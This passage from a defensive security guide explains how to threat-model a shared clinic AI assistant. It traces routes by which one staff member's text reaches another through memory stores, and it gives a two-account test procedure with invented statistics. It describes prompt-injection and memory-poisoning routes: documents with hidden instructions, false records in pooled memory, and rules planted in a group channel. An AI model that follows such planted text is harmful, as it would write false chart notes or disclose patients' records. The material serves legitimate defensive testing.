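OWASP's guide uses four general questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what is the team building, how could it fail, how should the team respond, and was the response adequate? Sunil and colleagues' threat model for a records agent, described at the start, is more detailed. Both approaches work for a shared agent, but the records-agent model covers one attacker and one victim, and a shared agent can have many of each.

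Thirty staff make 30 × 29 = 870 possible combinations of one person affecting another. It is easier to group them by role. Doctors, nurses and receptionists give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, including harm between two people in the same role. The operator can then go through these steps:

1. **List the people and what they trust one another to do.** Include people who never message the agent but whose text it reads, such as patients who fill in forms. "Colleagues trust each other" is too vague. The receptionist may change the doctor's appointments but not the doctor's prescriptions, and may not read psychiatric notes.
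2. **List every store.** This means memory banks, conversation histories, charts, shared folders, caches, saved instructions and any ratings used in training. Some stores don't contain readable text. Lin and colleagues describe a recommender that keeps each user's profile as the model's internal key-value state, which a search for documents and databases would miss.
3. **Mark who can cause a write to each store, and whose requests read it.** Count anyone whose text the agent might save, even if they have no permission to edit the store.
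4. **List the tools and the credentials behind them.** For each tool, note whether the agent can do more with it than the person asking could do alone, and whether anyone has to approve the action.
5. **Find the routes that satisfy all five conditions.** The harmful text has to reach a store, remain there, come back for someone else, be followed and have consequences. Cross out a route only if something specific makes one condition fail, such as a search filter that somebody has tested.
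6. **Rank the routes** by how many people they reach, how much harm they could do and whether the operator could reverse it.

#### Following text through several stores

Some notation makes step 3 easier. For each store s, let W(s) be the people who can cause a write to it, and R(s) the people whose requests read it. Text can pass from v to u if there is a store s with v in W(s) and u in R(s).

Text can also pass from one user to another in several steps, as when an assistant saves a summary of a shared document in the pooled memory. Checking each store separately would miss the connection between the person who edited the document and a colleague who only receives the summary. The operator should draw arrows from each writer to the stores they can write to, from each store to its readers, and from those readers to any store the agent writes to while serving them. Any path from one person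 to another is a way the first might affect the second.

Names in the software can make two users look isolated from each other when they aren't. OpenClaw warns that its session key only selects a conversation and doesn't authorise anyone to read it. Its named roles for teammates limit what each person's connection can do, but don't isolate users who might attack one another. An operator should draw a boundary on the diagram only where some part of the system blocks access.

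#### Routes that bypass the five conditions

The five conditions describe text that misleads an agent later. They don't cover a receptionist who asks an overprivileged agent for test results, or someone who times replies from a shared cache. Steps 2 and 4 should reveal both cases.

A shared quota is another exception. OWASP's guide describes an attacker who makes an agent use so many external services that legitimate users can't get service. If the clinic pays for 1,000 requests a day and one account can send all of them, that account can stop the doctor's assistant from working for the rest of the day. This is a cross-user effect even though no false record reaches the doctor's context window. A limit on each account would fix most of the problem, provided people can't easily get more accounts.

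#### How to rank the routes

It makes sense to rank threats of serious, irreversible harm first, however few people they affect, and to sort the rest by how many people they affect. Multiplying people, harm and reversibility into one score instead can rank a wrong telephone number on 2,000 letters above one patient receiving another patient's drug.

Reversibility depends on whether the harm can be undone and whether its cause can be removed. The clinic can cancel an appointment, but it can't make the receptionist forget a diagnosis. It must also be able to delete the record that caused the mistake, along with any summaries based on it. At this point, it is useful to ask a vendor whether its product meets Lin and colleagues' requirements for restoring an earlier memory and verifying deletion.

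The ranking deliberately omits likelihood. Published success rates come from particular models, prompts and stores, so a clinic would be guessing if it copied them into its own threat model. It can use the ranking to decide which routes to test, then use the results to decide what to fix.

### The clinic's four deployments

This table shows the results of the procedure for the doctor, the nurse and the receptionist, assuming the assistant can query records, book appointments, message patients and add notes to charts. In the last column, "the agent's memory" means the channel's history.

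| | Doctor's laptop | Private memories | Pooled memory | Group channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can message the agent | The doctor | Each person, separately | Each person, separately | Everyone, in one conversation |
| Stores that carry text between people | Charts and shared documents | Charts, shared documents and any shared cache | The same, plus the memory bank | Charts, shared documents and the channel's history |
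| Who can cause a write to the agent's memory | The doctor, and anyone whose text the agent reads for the doctor | The owner, and anyone whose text the agent reads for the owner | All staff, and anyone whose text the agent reads | All staff, and anyone whose text the agent reads |
| Whose requests read that memory | The doctor's | The owner's | Everyone's | Everyone's |
| Credentials | The doctor's | The asker's | The asker's | The service account's |
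| Main route from receptionist to doctor | A document with hidden instructions | A document or a link | Ordinary questions that leave a false record | A message that sets a rule for everyone |
| People one attempt can reach | The doctor | Each person who opens it | Everyone who asks something similar | Everyone in the channel |
| Worst likely harm | A false chart note in the doctor's name | The same, for any member of staff | Another patient's data in a clinical answer | Disclosure of records, or an action the receptionist couldn't take alone |
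| What the clinic can reverse | The false memory and the note, if someone notices | The same, one account at a time | The record, if it can find every copy | The rule, but not a disclosure |
| Priority | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

None of the main routes needs backend access. Even on the laptop, the receptionist only has to write something the doctor will ask the assistant to read. "Private" in the second column also means less protection than it seems to. Microsoft (2026) found that most major assistants accept links that fill in the user's message, so one click could start a write to the doctor's own memory.

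The group channel ranks first mainly because its credentials let the receptionist ask for records directly, and nobody can undo the disclosure. If the clinic limited the service account to appointments, the channel could still spread a bad rule but could no longer disclose records. The pooled memory would then rank first, because a doctor might act on the wrong patient's results.

The third and fourth columns also need separate entries for accidents. The nurse's count of last year's visits follows the same route as a false record about a patient, but the nurse has no motive to cause harm, and the accident will probably happen more often than the attack. The accident's worst likely harm is a wrong annual report, so it is much less severe than the attack. It may still be worth fixing first if the fix is easy, such as having the assistant state the dates it counted.

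Someone at the clinic could reasonably disagree with these priorities. A psychiatric practice might consider any disclosure worse than a wrong appointment, or even a wrong dose that a pharmacist would catch. Staff can use the table to discuss such disagreements about a particular row.

### A two-account test

The table shows which routes exist. To learn how often a route works, the clinic can make the same request from one account with and without earlier activity from another account. This is the comparison used earlier to define a cross-user effect, repeated enough times to tell an effect from chance.

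The clinic should do this on a copy of its system with invented patients:

1. Create two accounts with the real permissions of, say, a nurse and a doctor.
2. Fill the memory with a realistic number and variety of records, including correct ones about the subject of the test. An empty memory can make an attack look far more effective than it would be in use.
3. Save a snapshot of every store, including caches.
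4. Restore the snapshot, make the doctor's request in a new session, and record the answer, the retrieved records and any actions.
5. Restore the snapshot again, carry out the nurse's activity, and make the same request from the doctor's account.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, alternating between them.

Restoring the snapshot matters because the doctor's own request may enter the memory. If it did and the snapshot weren't restored, the second run could copy the first, and forty runs might amount to one answer repeated forty times. Alternating runs with and without the nurse's activity matters because the provider might update the model halfway through. If all the runs with the nurse's activity came after the update, nobody could tell whether the activity or the update had caused the difference.

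It helps to add a third set of runs in which the nurse asks ordinary questions on another subject before the doctor's request. If errors rise here too, the extra records, whatever they contain, may be crowding out useful ones or making the context window harder for the model to use.

#### A numerical example

Take the count of last year's visits, where the doctor's correct answer is 4,800. The clinic runs each version 40 times and gets these invented results:

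| What the nurse did first | Wrong answers in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Asked about other subjects | 1 |
| Asked for visits "last year", meaning the past 12 months | 9 |

The error rate rises from 2.5% to 22.5%. To see whether chance could explain this, compare the first and last rows, which contain ten errors between them. If the nurse's request made no difference, each group of 40 would be equally likely to contain any given error. The probability that at least nine of the ten would fall in the last group is

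[C(40,9) × C(40,1) + C(40,10)] / C(80,10) ≈ 0.007

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A split this lopsided would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time, so the nurse's request is very probably responsible. The second row suggests that the cause is its content and not simply the extra activity.

A smaller test could easily have missed this. With ten runs in each group, the clinic might have seen no errors without the nurse's request and two with it. If the request had no effect, both errors would still land in that group about 24% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that the request causes errors.

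Zero wrong answers in 40 runs is still compatible with a true error rate of about 7%, which could mean more than one wrong answer a week if the doctor makes 20 such requests a week. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without an error. A clinic might reasonably do 300 runs for a route that could show a doctor the wrong patient's data, and only 40 for one that could cause a reporting mistake.

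#### What to vary and what to check

The nurse should make innocent requests as well as deliberate attempts to mislead the agent. Testers should also vary the wording, since an agent may resist one version and follow another. It also helps to do a run that waits until the system has summarised or merged its memories. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which an agent's notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, so a record may become more persuasive after the nurse has finished.

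The clinic needs to check the agent's actions as well as the doctor's answer, since the agent may have misused another account along the way, as in the tests with stored logins. The log of retrieved items shows which of the five conditions stopped an attack. If the agent retrieved the false record in all 40 runs and ignored it every time, the clinic is relying on the model's judgement. If the agent never retrieved it, a filter or a better-matching record may have kept it out, and the clinic should find out which.

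To test for disclosure, the tester reverses the test. They put an invented fact in the doctor's private account, such as an appointment at a clinic that doesn't exist, and then try to obtain it from the receptionist's account. The fact can't have come from anywhere else, so one appearance proves a leak. On an OpenClaw gateway with default settings, the tester should ask the agent to search earlier sessions as well as its memory.

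Testing with two accounts won't reveal every attack. An attacker with ten accounts may succeed where an attacker with one fails, and reproducing a route through three people's sessions takes three accounts. The clinic could test the short routes first, then add accounts for any long route that ranks near the top.

### When to reopen the analysis

OWASP's guide calls threat modelling an ongoing process, which is true but doesn't tell a busy manager when to do it. The useful moments are those when someone's place in W(s) or R(s) changes, or when the agent gets new powers. For the clinic, these would include:

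- adding the assistant to a group channel, or inviting new people to an existing one;
- pooling memories that used to be private, including by adding a shared cache to save money;
- connecting a new tool or document store, or giving the service account more access;
- turning off an approval step;
- changing the model, the memory software or the way it retrieves records;
- letting patients, contractors or another clinic send text that the agent will read;
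- a change in trust, such as a dispute with an employee who still has an account;
- an unexplained answer that seems to refer to somebody else's work.

Some of these changes come from the vendor. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) examined the apps that OpenAI began allowing inside ChatGPT in October 2025. All connected apps share one conversation with the user, so text from one app can stay there and later take effect through another. The number of available apps grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026. An organisation that assessed ChatGPT in September 2025 would have had no reason to consider one app attacking through another, so its threat model would not have covered this risk when employees began connecting apps.

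This case involves apps instead of users, but the diagram changes in the same way. Each connected app is another party that can write to a conversation the others read. If the clinic's assistant were connected to such apps, even the doctor's private account would have several new writers.

An update can also close a route. After Cisco reported the attack on Claude Code's memory, Anthropic closed the route Cisco had found by no longer putting user memories in the system prompt, the part of the context window that models usually treat as most authoritative. A team that had banned the memory feature because of the attack could then have tested again and perhaps lifted the ban.

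The clinic can write down each assumption with the setting it depends on and who can change it. For example, "the receptionist can't read test results through the assistant" depends on the assistant using the asker's login, which the software company controls. When the company proposes a shared account so that the assistant can work in Slack, the clinic needs to recheck only the rows that depend on that login setting. Rewriting the whole threat model after each change would be too much work, and people would soon stop doing it.
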